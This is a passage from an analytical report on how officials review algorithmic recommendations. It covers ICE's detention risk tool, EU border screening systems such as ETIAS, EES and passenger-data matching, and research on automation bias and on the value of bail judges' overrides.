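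The Home Office also does not appear to have published how often its officials accept IPIC's recommendations. Managers can generate reports on all activity in the system over a week, a month or six months, so the department could probably calculate the figure easily. Publishing it would help, but a high acceptance rate, like a low override rate, would not show whether officials had really reviewed the cases. A better test, which the United States came close to running in 2017, is to change the tool's advice while the officials and the cases stay the same.

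### How the American detention tool works

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced its Risk Classification Assessment nationally in January 2013 to help officers decide whom to detain while a deportation case is pending. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) describes the procedure using records of about 33,000 cases from ICE's New York office.

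ICE makes its first custody decision within 48 hours. An officer interviews the person and combines the answers with immigration records and the FBI's criminal database. The assessment tool first covers vulnerabilities, such as pregnancy, serious illness or a history of torture. It then checks whether the law makes detention mandatory, for example because of certain convictions or a final deportation order. If so, it recommends detention whatever the person's risk. For everyone else, it scores public safety and flight risk. The public-safety score reflects the seriousness, number and date of any offences. The flight-risk score originally reflected ties such as family, a stable address and years of residence. The tool converts each score to a low, medium or high rating and bases its recommendation on the combination.

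At first the tool had four possible recommendations:

- release
- detention with the option of bond, a sum of money that secures a person's release
- detention without bond
- referral to a supervisor without a recommended outcome

The officer states whether he agrees with the recommendation, and has to give reasons if he does not. A supervisor then reads it and the officer's comments and makes the final decision.

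Belsher, a lawyer quoted in The Intercept (2020), says that ICE does not tell people their risk level and gives them only a basic form stating that it has decided to detain them. They cannot submit evidence at this stage or challenge the decision within the agency. They can ask an immigration judge to review it, but Koulish and Evans note that this can take weeks or months, which people usually spend in detention.

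ICE then shortened the list of recommendations. According to a court declaration by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020), ICE removed the bond option around February 2015, under President Obama, and the release option around June 2017, under President Trump. After the second change, the tool could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor.

### What happened when release disappeared

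ICE made the second change to the software all at once, on 5 June 2017, which allowed Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, to measure its effect. He used a regression discontinuity in time, which compares decisions made shortly before a date with decisions made shortly after it. The people ICE processed in the first days of June probably resembled those it processed a week later, and the officers and the law were the same. Gradual trends, such as a slow hardening of attitudes, would not produce an abrupt shift on one day. If releases suddenly drop on that day, the software change is the most likely cause.

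Releases, including releases on bond, fell by about half, from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent. The tool now recommended detention in more than nine of ten cases, and officers overrode that recommendation only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release, which offset part of that increase.

This is much stronger evidence of the software's influence than a low override rate alone, because people whom the tool would previously have recommended for release were still arriving after 5 June. If officers had been deciding every case independently, they would have overridden the new recommendations often enough to keep releases near their old level. Instead, releases fell by about half when the option was removed.

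Hausman could not separate the effects of all the changes ICE made that day. The agency also altered the flight-risk scores and cut the tool's referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, which meant that many fewer cases reached a supervisor without a recommendation attached. The data include no demographic information, so he could not tell whether some nationalities or racial groups lost more than others. Officers may have followed the new recommendations because they read them as instructions from above, not because doing so was easier. Under either explanation, a person's chance of release depended on a software update, but the remedies would differ, because reducing paperwork would help officers who are short of time but not those who fear their superiors.

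The pattern of overrides suggests that paperwork was not the main obstacle to overriding the tool. Officers had to explain any disagreement with it, whether it recommended release or detention. Yet Hausman found that before the change, they rejected well over half of its recommendations to release people and almost none of its recommendations to detain them. Judges who set bail in criminal cases behave differently. In one setting that Hausman cites, they overrode 12 percent of recommendations for release and more than half of those for detention. Judges are independent, whereas ICE officers answer to supervisors. Officers also have more to fear from releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime than from detaining someone who would have caused no trouble, because needless detentions rarely come to light. Defaults seem to influence officials much more when they match what officials are already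 inclined to do.

### How officers changed the software

The assessment began as an attempt to make ICE more lenient. Members of the Obama administration expected officers to resist a softer detention policy and hoped that a standard score would nudge them towards releasing people who posed little risk. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) tracked the results across 1.4 million cases between 2012 and 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the algorithm. Officers often disagreed with the tool, mostly because they wanted harsher outcomes. In an early version, they objected to about 33 percent of low security-risk ratings and about 18 percent of high ones.

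ICE treated these objections as a fault in the software. According to Koulish and Evans, it has said that it judges the tool partly by how often staff override it. In January 2014 headquarters told its field offices that it was changing the scoring so that supervisors would need to override fewer recommendations. The new version gave more weight to criminal records, and fewer people received a low rating. By 2016 officers objected to about 20 percent of low ratings and less than 2 percent of high ones. ICE had brought the tool's ratings closer to what staff already wanted, so these figures alone don't show that staff had learned to trust it.

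A log of overrides can inform an agency or mislead it, because it records where officials and software disagree but not who was right. To find out, ICE could have checked whether people its officers wanted to detain, but the agency released, later missed their hearings or committed crimes. Fitting the algorithm to its users' preferences reduces disagreement whether or not those preferences are sound.

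There is some evidence that politics affected those preferences. On Monday 26 September 2016, the ICE officers' union endorsed Donald Trump for president. Koulish and Calvo report that officers objected to about 26 percent of low-risk ratings in the surrounding weeks, but to 43.5 percent on that Tuesday and 53.1 percent on the Wednesday, although the algorithm had not changed. Those two days include a few hundred such cases at most, and the estimated effect in the statistical model is smaller. The endorsement widened the gap between objections to low and high ratings by about 4.6 percentage points in that model. Even so, it is hard to think of anything in the case files that would explain so sudden a change.

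A similar sequence preceded the removal of the release option. In New York, overrides of recommendations for people at low risk to public safety rose from about 15 percent in February 2017 to almost 40 percent in May. They fell quickly in June, once the tool had stopped recommending release. Koulish and Evans conclude that the officers had in effect trained the algorithm. The timing is consistent with that conclusion, but in February the new administration had told officers to treat all immigration violations alike, whatever a person's record or risk. That instruction could explain both the overrides and the new software. The 2014 memo is better evidence that officers influenced the design, because it states the purpose of the changes. In *Punishing with Impunity* (2021), Koulish and Evans go further and argue that officers' punitive use of detention defeated reform from above.

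Some officers were already using overrides to reject release more often during the spring, so the abrupt fall in June that Hausman found reflects only what the software added, not the full effect of the new detention policy. The change in New York was far larger over a longer period. Of the people the tool rated low on both scales, ICE released between 50 and 70 percent until February 2015, 30 to 40 percent later that year, and less than 5 percent under Trump's versions of the tool.

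### Releases against the tool's advice since 2022

HSToday summarises later figures from a June 2024 report by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, the tool recommended detention for 339,478 people, and ICE released 11,754 of them, or about 3.5 percent. The tool had rated 328 of those released as a high risk to public safety and 11,608 as a high flight risk. The inspector general sampled 266 records and found that officers and supervisors had not sufficiently justified the release in 190 of them, or 71 percent.

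An agency whose officials seldom override the software can still produce thousands of overrides. The missing justifications also suggest that the duty to explain an override did not stop a determined officer, who could apparently write very little and still obtain the release. ICE had no one to send such records back for correction. The office that had overseen the assessments closed in January 2017, and the agency did not reassign its work.

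ICE failed to assess 43 percent of the people it detained in fiscal year 2022 and 33 percent in 2023. In 2023 the New York and Newark offices assessed everyone, while Denver assessed about a quarter. Officers in places with low rates said that each field office could "do things their way". The program's default could not influence officers who never opened it, so detention decisions in those offices owed more to local habit or to instructions from elsewhere.

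The inspector general sampled only releases. In the other 327,724 cases, ICE followed the recommendation to detain, and officers did not have to write down why they agreed. Some of those detentions may have been as poorly reasoned as the releases, but the inspector general could not tell from this sample. ICE agreed to the inspector general's recommendations to put an office in charge of the tool and adopt a formal policy on its use, including how staff should justify their decisions, especially when they depart from the tool's advice. Better records are worth having, but requiring fuller reasons mainly for departures makes release more work without making detention any harder.

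Less is known about how ICE has used the assessment under the detention policy of 2025 and 2026. In July 2025 the agency told its staff to treat people who had entered the country without inspection as subject to mandatory detention, even if they had lived there for years. In September the Board of Immigration Appeals, which sets precedents for immigration judges, adopted the same reading of the law in *Matter of Yajure Hurtado*. Federal courts have disagreed about whether it is correct. In the tool's original design, a finding that detention is mandatory determines the recommendation regardless of the risk scores. If the tool still works this way, the assessment can do little for the people affected except record a result that the policy has already determined. There seem to be no public figures on how often officers ran or overrode it in these two years, and it is unclear whether the tool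 can once again recommend release.

### Defaults as a way of making policy

It is reasonable for elected leaders to direct the officials who work for them, and a default is a fairly mild way to do so. Officers could still recommend release after June 2017, which a direct order to detain would not have allowed. Leaders also have good reason to want this kind of influence. Lipsky describes housing officials in Boston who wrecked an integration plan because they disliked it, and many ICE officers plainly disliked Obama's detention policy. The first version of the assessment, in 2013, was also an attempt to steer officers, in that case towards release. Anyone who approved of it needs a stronger objection to the 2017 change than that it steered staff.

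Hausman suggests that policy changes made through an algorithm should be as transparent as any others. The Trump administration was open about wanting stricter enforcement, but its removal of the release option came to light through a Reuters investigation. The Obama administration had been no more open about removing bond two years earlier. Lawyers and members of Congress can contest a published rule that nobody will be released far more easily than thousands of separate decisions, each approved by an officer and a supervisor who were supposedly free to decide otherwise.

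The stronger complaint is that the law required individual judgement. Koulish and Evans explain that where detention is not mandatory, the regulations call for a case-by-case decision based on danger and flight risk. A president can tell officers to give danger more weight in these decisions but cannot lawfully tell them to stop weighing cases, and software that recommends detention for nearly everyone comes close to doing that. By 2018 the New York office was detaining without bond almost everyone its own tool rated low on both risks. Because the tool was still called a risk assessment, and staff still entered the answers and reviewed the result, a blanket policy looked like a series of individual decisions.

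These objections do not rule out all defaults. A government could announce that its software will recommend detention for a defined group, provided the law allows it to decide for the group as a whole, and then defend that choice in public and in court. The Home Office has been less open about IPIC. It refuses to say exactly which actions the tool recommends, arguing that migrants could make "spurious claims" to lower their priority. This is a fair reason to withhold the precise criteria but not the list of actions, because knowing that software can recommend detention does not show migrants how to avoid it.

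## Automated checks on travellers and the officer's remaining part

Home Office caseworkers and ICE officers have a person's file in front of them when they accept or reject the software's recommendation. At airports and ports, software often has its greatest effect earlier, when it selects which travellers an officer examines. A border guard can have no say in that selection, even if she has full authority over the travellers sent to her.

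### One journey to Lisbon

Suppose an engineer from Toronto flies to Lisbon for two weeks in 2028. Canadians need no visa for a short stay, but by then she will probably need an authorisation from the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), which the EU has not yet launched. She fills in an online form and pays €20. Software compares her answers with police and migration databases, a watchlist, and risk indicators, which combine traits such as age range, nationality, city of residence and occupation. If nothing matches, the software issues the authorisation and no official reads the form. Most applicants should get an answer within minutes, according to Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe* (2026).

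If there is a match, the EU's ETIAS regulation of 2018 requires staff at Frontex, the EU's border agency, to check whether it concerns the traveller. If it does, or if they cannot tell, the form goes to officials in one of the member states. They see her application and what triggered the match, can ask her for documents or an interview, and then grant or refuse the authorisation. They must refuse if her passport is recorded as stolen or if there is an alert for refusing her entry. But if she merely fits a risk indicator, the regulation forbids an automatic refusal and requires them to assess her individually. She can appeal in the country that refused her.

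Her airline also sends her booking record to Portugal's passenger information unit, an office that every member state must designate to fight terrorism and serious crime. The record includes her itinerary, contact details, means of payment and baggage. Before she lands, software compares it with databases of wanted people and with criteria the unit set in advance, such as ways of booking and travelling that investigators associate with serious crime. Nobody in the unit needs to look at her record unless the software finds a match. If it does, an official reads the record and decides whether to pass it to the police or another authority, which may question her at the airport. The Court of Justice of the EU (2022) sets out this procedure in its judgment in case C-817/19.

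In Lisbon she goes through the Entry/Exit System (EES), the EU's register of short-stay visitors, which has replaced passport stamps. On her first visit she scans her passport and gives her fingerprints and a facial image. On later visits she may be able to use an automated gate, which reads the passport, compares her face with the stored image and checks the databases. The gate then opens or directs her to a desk.

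An automated gate cannot refuse a traveller entry. Under the EU's border code, only an authority empowered by national law can do that. In practice this is the border police, who must state their reasons on a standard form that the traveller can use in an appeal. The officer at the desk sees her passport, her past entries and exits, and the check that failed, and he can ask why she has come. An ETIAS authorisation does not oblige him to admit her.

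Officers still rely on their own judgement when they turn people away. By July 2026 the register had recorded 110 million journeys into and out of the area and about 44,500 refusals, roughly one per 2,500 journeys, according to IamExpat's *Summer delays expected at airports as EU rejects calls to pause EES* (2026). The most common reason was the lack of an appropriate justification for the visit, which an officer has to judge from the traveller's documents and answers. The second most common was overstaying the 90-day limit, which software can calculate. It is unclear how many of the refused travellers had first been directed to the desk by a machine.

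### Why most matches are wrong

Suppose that 1,000,000 travellers include 100 whom the police have good reason to stop. A screening system finds 90 of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of everyone else. But 0.1 percent of 999,900 people is about 1,000, so the system produces about 1,090 matches in all:

share of matches that are right = 90 ÷ (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8 percent

An officer who confirms every match is wrong about eleven times in twelve because the base rate, the share of real targets among all travellers, is only one in 10,000 here. With so many innocent people to screen, even a very small error rate produces far more wrong matches than right ones.

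The screening is still useful because a flagged traveller is about 800 times as likely to be a target as one picked at random, and officials have 1,090 records to read instead of a million. A match gives them good reason to look at someone's record, but it is weak grounds for stopping her from travelling.

Careful review makes the remaining matches much more likely to be right. If reviewers clear 95 percent of the innocent people and mistakenly clear 5 percent of the targets, about 50 innocent people and 85 targets remain, so 63 percent of the remaining matches are right. If reviewers merely sign off on the matches, all 1,000 innocent people remain under suspicion. Rejecting every match is no better, because it lets through all 90 targets that the software found, even though the reviewer would be right eleven times in twelve.

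### The passenger-data judgment

In its judgment, the Court of Justice of the EU cites a European Commission review of passenger screening in 2018 and 2019. Officials who checked the automated matches individually found that the software had wrongly identified at least five out of six people it flagged.

The case began in Belgium, where a human-rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the national law implementing the EU's passenger-data directive. *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU’s highest court*, by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, argues that five wrong matches in six should have been enough to prove the screening unsuitable for its purpose. The Court disagreed because the screening had already identified some passengers who posed a risk. But it held that the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning of the subsequent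 verification" by people.

The judges did not say how many wrong matches would be too many, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, points out. A single limit would be hard to justify, because the harm depends on what happens to passengers before an official reviews the match. An official who reads a booking record and discards the match has intruded on the passenger's privacy, which the Court took seriously, but has not delayed her journey. The same error rate, five wrong matches in six, would be much harder to defend if police stopped every matched passenger before checking the match.

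The Court read the directive as imposing several duties:

- The passenger information unit has to review every match individually, whether it came from a database or from the preset criteria.
- It may not pass a match on unless the review leaves a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime, or if it has reason to believe the result is discriminatory.
- Member states have to give reviewers clear and objective criteria, and units have to keep records of their reviews.
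- The police and other authorities may not take a decision that seriously affects someone on the automated result alone. Where appropriate, they have to prefer the reviewer's finding to the software's.

The preset criteria must also take account of facts that point towards innocence, and units must revise them regularly to reduce wrong matches. A member state may extend the screening to flights within the EU only if it faces a real terrorist threat, present or foreseeable, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the ruling, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022).

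The Court ruled out self-learning systems that can change the criteria, or the weight each one carries, without human intervention or review. It reasoned partly that if nobody can tell why a program produced a match, it is hard for an official to check the match or for the passenger to challenge it in court. A model trained once and then left unchanged does not change its own criteria, so the ruling's wording may not cover it. But if its workings are opaque, the Court's reasoning applies to it equally. The ruling covers only passenger data. The EU's AI Act governs other systems but makes exceptions for border control.

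A passenger whom the reviewers clear may never learn that the software flagged her. The Court said that people must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work so that they can decide whether to go to court. *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, says this appears to require notifying people about matches. Verfassungsblog interprets the judgment similarly for matches that reviewers have confirmed, and noted in 2023 that most national laws did not expressly provide for such notification.

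### Why reviewers rejected so many matches

Even before the Court had spelled out their duties, the reviewers of 2018 and 2019 did more than approve the software's output. The directive already required them to check each match, and they could stop a wrong match without persuading a superior or altering the software. They also dealt only with passengers the software had flagged, a small part of everyone on board, and had no queue in front of them.

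Their matches were probably easier to disprove than most predictions. Booking data are unverified, as the Court noted, so an innocent passenger can match a wanted man with a similar name, and a date of birth may show that they are different people. An ICE officer who doubts a high flight-risk score cannot look up whether the person will miss a future hearing. Fear of blame does not seem to have stopped the reviewers from overruling the software, although wrongly clearing a terrorist would be a far worse mistake than most officials make. People may find it easier to overrule software when they can point to a fact that shows it is wrong.

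As with ICE's overrides, the rejections do not show whether the reviewers were right. The judgment does not give the number of dangerous passengers whom reviewers mistakenly cleared, which would be hard to obtain. The high share of rejections reflects poor matching as well as careful review.

### The Entry/Exit System in late 2026

The EES has given border officers more work per traveller without a matching increase in staff. Countries began using it on 12 October 2025, and it has been fully operational in the 29 Schengen countries since 10 April 2026, according to ABC Color's *Sector turístico pide suspender la recogida de datos biométricos en las fronteras* (2026). Corry (2026) reports in *European border queues lengthen as ees flexibility rules expire* that the time needed to process a passenger rose from 20 seconds to 90. If five officers process 200 such passengers from one flight without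 kiosks, the last passenger waits about 13 minutes at the old speed and an hour at the new one.

Border authorities coped largely by suspending parts of the system. Lisbon's airport stopped the biometric checks (fingerprints and facial images) for three months at the start of 2026 after passengers waited seven hours, according to Biometric Update's *EU countries allowed temporary suspension of EES after rollout complete in April* (2026). On 23 May, French police at Dover stopped requiring biometric registration during a holiday rush. Processing time for tourist traffic fell from two and a half hours to about 50 minutes the same day, but queues on the roads to the port did not shrink, according to LBC's *French authorities 'suspend new EU border checks'* (2026). Fewer cars may have arrived later in the day, but the suspension was probably the main cause of such a rapid fall.

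The formal right to suspend the biometric checks expired on 6 September. Corry reports waits of 150 minutes in Prague and 41 in Paris on the first day without it. But Gibraltar Chronicle's *Nine countries delay full EES checks amid technical problems* (2026) cites a Sunday Times report that at least nine countries, including France, Germany and Italy, had told the Commission they would not fully enforce the system until it worked properly, and that Brussels informally allowed this. Border officials in Greece appear to have unofficially exempted British passengers, according to LBC's *Fears of renewed queues for travellers* (2026). The tourism industry expects stricter enforcement from January 2027 and has asked the EU to allow suspensions again.

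The most consequential human intervention in the EES during 2026 was suspending part of the system at individual crossings. Governments and senior police can do this, but the officer in the booth cannot. A suspension shortens queues, but it doesn't help a traveller whose record is wrong, and it leaves gaps in the records that later checks depend on.

Technical faults have caused further gaps. In some countries, fingerprints and facial images did not reach the central database. In others, officers could not open travellers' existing files and had to register them again. Such faults could also harm people who have done nothing wrong. If the register fails to record the Canadian engineer's departure, she may appear to have overstayed when she next visits, and she no longer has a passport stamp to prove she left. An officer can accept a boarding pass or a hotel bill from her home country as evidence,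 but only if he has time to look at it and does not assume the database is right.

The delays are concentrated in certain places. The European Commission acknowledged difficulties at about 20 of roughly 1,500 crossing points and refused to suspend the whole system for the summer. In a survey by ABTA, a British travel association, 46 percent of visitors to Europe had gone through full checks. Of those, half waited less than 30 minutes and 13 percent waited about an hour, according to UA.News' *ABTA urges Britons not to apply for ETIAS before system launches*. Most of the strongest warnings come from airlines and airports, which lose money when passengers are late and do not bear the consequences of weaker border checks. Still, governments themselves declined to enforce the system, which suggests that the trouble was real.

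ETIAS will add another stage to the sorting, but as of November 2026 it had no official launch date. The Commission had planned to launch it in the last quarter of 2026. By 19 October its official page no longer gave a date, as УНІАН's *ЄС досі не визначився з датою запуску системи платного в'їзду ETIAS* (2026) reports. A Czech embassy notice said 2027, and Poland reportedly expected a launch between April and June. Applications will be voluntary for at least six months after the launch. Since the system is not yet running, there is no evidence of how often its officials will overrule a match.

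### Automated gates and the travellers nobody examines

Automated gates could relieve much of this pressure, because one officer can supervise several gates while colleagues deal with difficult cases. The gates also apply the same test to everyone, provided the face-matching software works equally well for all groups.

The evidence that automated gates shorten queues is mostly indirect. ACI Europe, the airports' association, listed limited use of the gates among the causes of worsening waits, along with shortages of border staff and faulty kiosks, according to CAPA's *ACI EUROPE calls for EES suspension option during summer 2026* (2026). In France, the airport gates still did not accept British or American passports in February 2026. Opening gates to people who have already registered would presumably shorten the queue for the desks. But there seem to be no public figures comparing waits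 at the same airport before and after such a change, and a gate saves little time if a missing file sends the traveller to an officer anyway.

The EU wants to do more checks before travellers arrive. On 1 December 2026 its governments and parliament provisionally agreed on a travel app, according to the Council of the EU's *EU agrees on digital travel system to make travel easier* (2026). Berliner Zeitung's *EU-Reise-App* (2026) reports that travellers could use it to send their passport data and facial image ahead, and that officers could check these up to 36 hours before the crossing. The app will be voluntary, travellers will still need their passports, and the app may take up to four years to become available once the law is in force. One aim is to let officers concentrate on crossings already marked as suspicious, according to NTV's *Schengen sınırlarında yeni sistem* (2026).

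A traveller whom no system flags loses almost nothing when these arrangements remove human contact. She enters Portugal as she wanted, and faster than if an officer had questioned her. Most people at a border benefit from not meeting an officer, and a rule that required one to look at everybody would mainly produce queues and hurried glances. An Australian who needs care at home is in a different position, because an algorithm can give him too little care without anyone noticing.

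Some travellers may lose protection when a gate replaces an officer. An officer at a desk might notice that a child seems afraid of the adult she is travelling with, but a gate opens if both passports are valid and both faces match. Officers who meet only flagged travellers also see fewer ordinary ones to compare them with. Border agencies can limit both problems by keeping some officers free to watch the hall and sending families with children to staffed desks.

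They could also send a random sample of unflagged travellers to an officer. This would help them find common faults, such as missing exit records, but would do little to find rare threats. In the earlier example, the software missed ten targets among the almost 999,000 people it did not flag. A random sample of 1,000 of those people would have about a one-in-a-hundred chance of including any of the ten.

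## Why officials who may disagree with a system seldom do

Officials seldom disagree with software, even when they are allowed to. ICE officers, for instance, rarely release anyone whom their tool recommends detaining. However, the officials who checked automated passenger matches in Europe rejected most of them.

Suppose a caseworker accepts 98 of the 100 recommendations she receives in a week. Any of these causes could explain it, alone or together:

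- Automation bias: she accepts the output even when the file contradicts it.
- Caseload: she has no time to open the file.
- Fear of blame: she expects more trouble from a mistaken override than from a mistaken agreement.
- Lack of information: she knows nothing about the case that the software has not already used.
- Justified trust: the software is usually right, and she has learned this from experience.

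An agency that wants better decisions has to know why its officials seldom disagree with the system. More staff will not help a caseworker who is afraid of her manager. Training caseworkers to be sceptical will do harm if the software is accurate and their hunches are poor.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

Much of the research on automation bias comes from aviation. Researchers call it an error of omission when a pilot overlooks a fault because no alarm sounded, and an error of commission when a pilot acts on a false alarm although other evidence contradicts it. In the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, people ignore software once they have seen it make a mistake, sometimes even when they know it predicts better than they do.

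Whether officials defer to a system or distrust it may depend on the task. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, point out that studies of automation bias mostly concern diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer, while studies of algorithm aversion mostly concern predictions, which nobody can check at the time. Public officials do both kinds of work. They may have to establish whether a claimant's son lives with her, or predict whether a defendant will turn up in court.

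Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, tested for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. In the first, 605 participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about that teacher. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The first group was no more likely to follow the prediction than the second.

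The second experiment, with 904 participants, gave the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background to test selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice mainly when it matches what one already believes. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from software or a person again made no significant difference.

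The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results when pursuing parents over childcare benefits. That is plausible, but civil servants may simply differ from the general public, and a single experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

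These results count against the idea that people defer more readily to software than to human experts. They do not show that people resist bad advice, because participants who gave in equally to both would produce the same null result. An experiment of this kind also leaves out most of what might make an official defer at work, such as a queue of cases or a manager who reads the override log.

*‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment with Dutch police officers and a realistic mock-up of a predictive-policing system. Much as selective adherence would predict, the officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on trust. Officers who work this way will catch some of the software's mistakes, but a fair system will not correct their prejudices, because they discount the recommendations they disagree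 with.

A similar pattern appears in real bail cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in which judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, and judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely. The gap in detention between the two groups grew after courts adopted the tool. An overall override rate would not reveal this, because it counts overrides that correct the software together with those that express prejudice.

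### Call screeners who saw the wrong score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a rare test of whether officials notice when real recommendations are wrong. Call screeners at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 a statistical tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on records of earlier welfare contacts, criminal justice, behavioural health and public benefits. One part of the tool predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home. If that prediction scores 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

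For more than a year, some of the tool's inputs were wrong, mainly because database queries returned zeros instead of the true values. Most scores were still correct or nearly correct, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores the tool should have displayed for 11,802 reports and compared screeners' decisions with both the displayed and the recalculated scores.

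The screeners used the tool. Before it arrived, they sent 58 percent of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label for investigation, and afterwards they sent 71 percent. The share of all calls sent for investigation stayed at around 45 percent, probably because the county investigates as many cases as it has staff for. But the screeners did not always follow the mandatory label. They sent only 66 percent of the cases that appeared on screen as mandatory for investigation, even though closing one meant asking a supervisor. Among cases labelled mandatory because of the fault, the share was 57 percent.

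Screeners were much better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher, against around 30 percent of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15 percent of the second. Scores that were too high made little difference to the screeners' decisions except in the highest band. When a value is wrongly recorded as zero, part of a family's history is often missing, and a screener who finds the missing record has a concrete reason to act. It is probably harder to notice that a family's record does not justify a score of 14.

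This comparison measures agreement with a properly working tool rather than accuracy, because even the corrected score can be wrong about a child. The social workers' decisions are a better check, although they may have relied on the same family history. A screener may also be right to close a correctly flagged case, for example if the county investigated the same family a month earlier.

The screeners probably did well because they had evidence besides the score. They heard the call, and they had both the access and the time to check the county's databases, where the records were still correct. They had also learned the job before the tool was introduced. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterward would do as well without that experience. Every agency will face this question as its older staff retire.

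An official who sees only what the software displays may be unable to tell when it is wrong. Suppose a language model summarises a forty-page file and leaves out a letter from a claimant's doctor. A caseworker may think carefully about the summary and still approve the wrong result, because nothing in it suggests that the letter exists. Telling her to be more sceptical would achieve little unless she also had the file and the time to read it.

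### Bail judges and the value of their overrides

Disagreeing with software is useful only if the person who disagrees is right often enough. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, measured this in 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic American city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18 percent of all its recommendations, but 54 percent of its recommendations to detain.

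A stricter judge tends to have fewer failures (missed court dates or arrests) among the people she releases, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 16 of them fail. At the same rate, the algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest scores. If 13 of those would have failed, the judge's choices led to three avoidable failures.

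But the judge detained some of the algorithm's 80, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. The city assigned judges to cases by shift, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Very lenient judges released almost everyone below a given score, and their results indicate how that whole group behaves when free. Angelova and colleagues extrapolated from the pattern across judges to estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone in that group.

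On average, the judges' overrides increased failures by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of the judges did worse than it and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent would have done at least as well by tossing a coin. The journal version by Angelova and colleagues also reports that 90 percent underperformed.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and what a defendant could afford to pay. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic traits such as race, and too much to facts such as an out-of-state address. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had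 committed a serious violent offence while on release. The two groups had similar amounts of experience, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

This is good evidence that deference can be justified. A typical judge in that city would have made fewer mistakes by agreeing with the algorithm more often, and urging the judges to exercise more independent judgement would probably have made matters worse. But bail is an unusually favourable setting for an algorithm, because the law tells judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, which a court can count afterwards. An official who decides whether disability support is "reasonable and necessary" has no such measure, and an algorithm that predicts one outcome well may leave out others that the law requires her to weigh.

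The judges also had little information of their own. They usually decided from a report before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. An Australian assessor who has spent hours in someone's home should have much more information than the algorithm does, so the bail court result is a weak argument for denying her an override.

### Blame and caseload

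An official can be confident that the software is wrong and still decide that saying so is not worth the risk. She can point to the recommendation if she follows it and the result is bad, but she is responsible for any mistake she makes by overriding it.

The economist Alex Albright used Kentucky's bail system to separate the effect of this motive from that of the information an algorithm provides. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges there received lenient recommendations in some cases but not in others, and that the recommendations changed their decisions even though the underlying risk predictions stayed the same. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision 30 to 40 percent more likely. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the consequences of a mistake for the judge. The recommendation could also have worked as a default or as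 a signal of what the state wanted, but the judges were not responding to new facts about the defendant's risk.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that bail judges facing a competitive partisan election became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. The judges seem to have feared headlines about someone they had released against the algorithm's advice, since automation bias and a lack of information would not vary with the electoral calendar.

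De-Arteaga and colleagues cite other research suggesting that accountability makes people less prone to automation bias. The findings are compatible if the effect depends on what people have to answer for. Officials who must show that they checked the evidence have a reason to check it, while those who must only avoid a particular disaster have a reason to choose whatever looks safest, regardless of the evidence. ICE officers seem closer to the second position, since they rejected most recommendations to release and almost none to detain.

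The effect of caseload is harder to isolate, because busy offices differ from quiet ones in other ways. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on decision support, though much of that work took place outside public administration. But the bail judges spent only a few minutes on each case and still rejected over half of the recommendations to detain. People short of time fall back on habit, so a heavier caseload will mean fewer overrides in an office where officials usually click "accept", but a hurried official with strong opinions may override more.

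### When review reduces errors

For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a claimant qualifies for an allowance, a simple calculation shows how good a reviewer has to be. Let e be the share of cases the software gets wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct results that the reviewer wrongly changes. The errors that remain after review are the software errors the reviewer missed and the correct results the reviewer wrongly changed.

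final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

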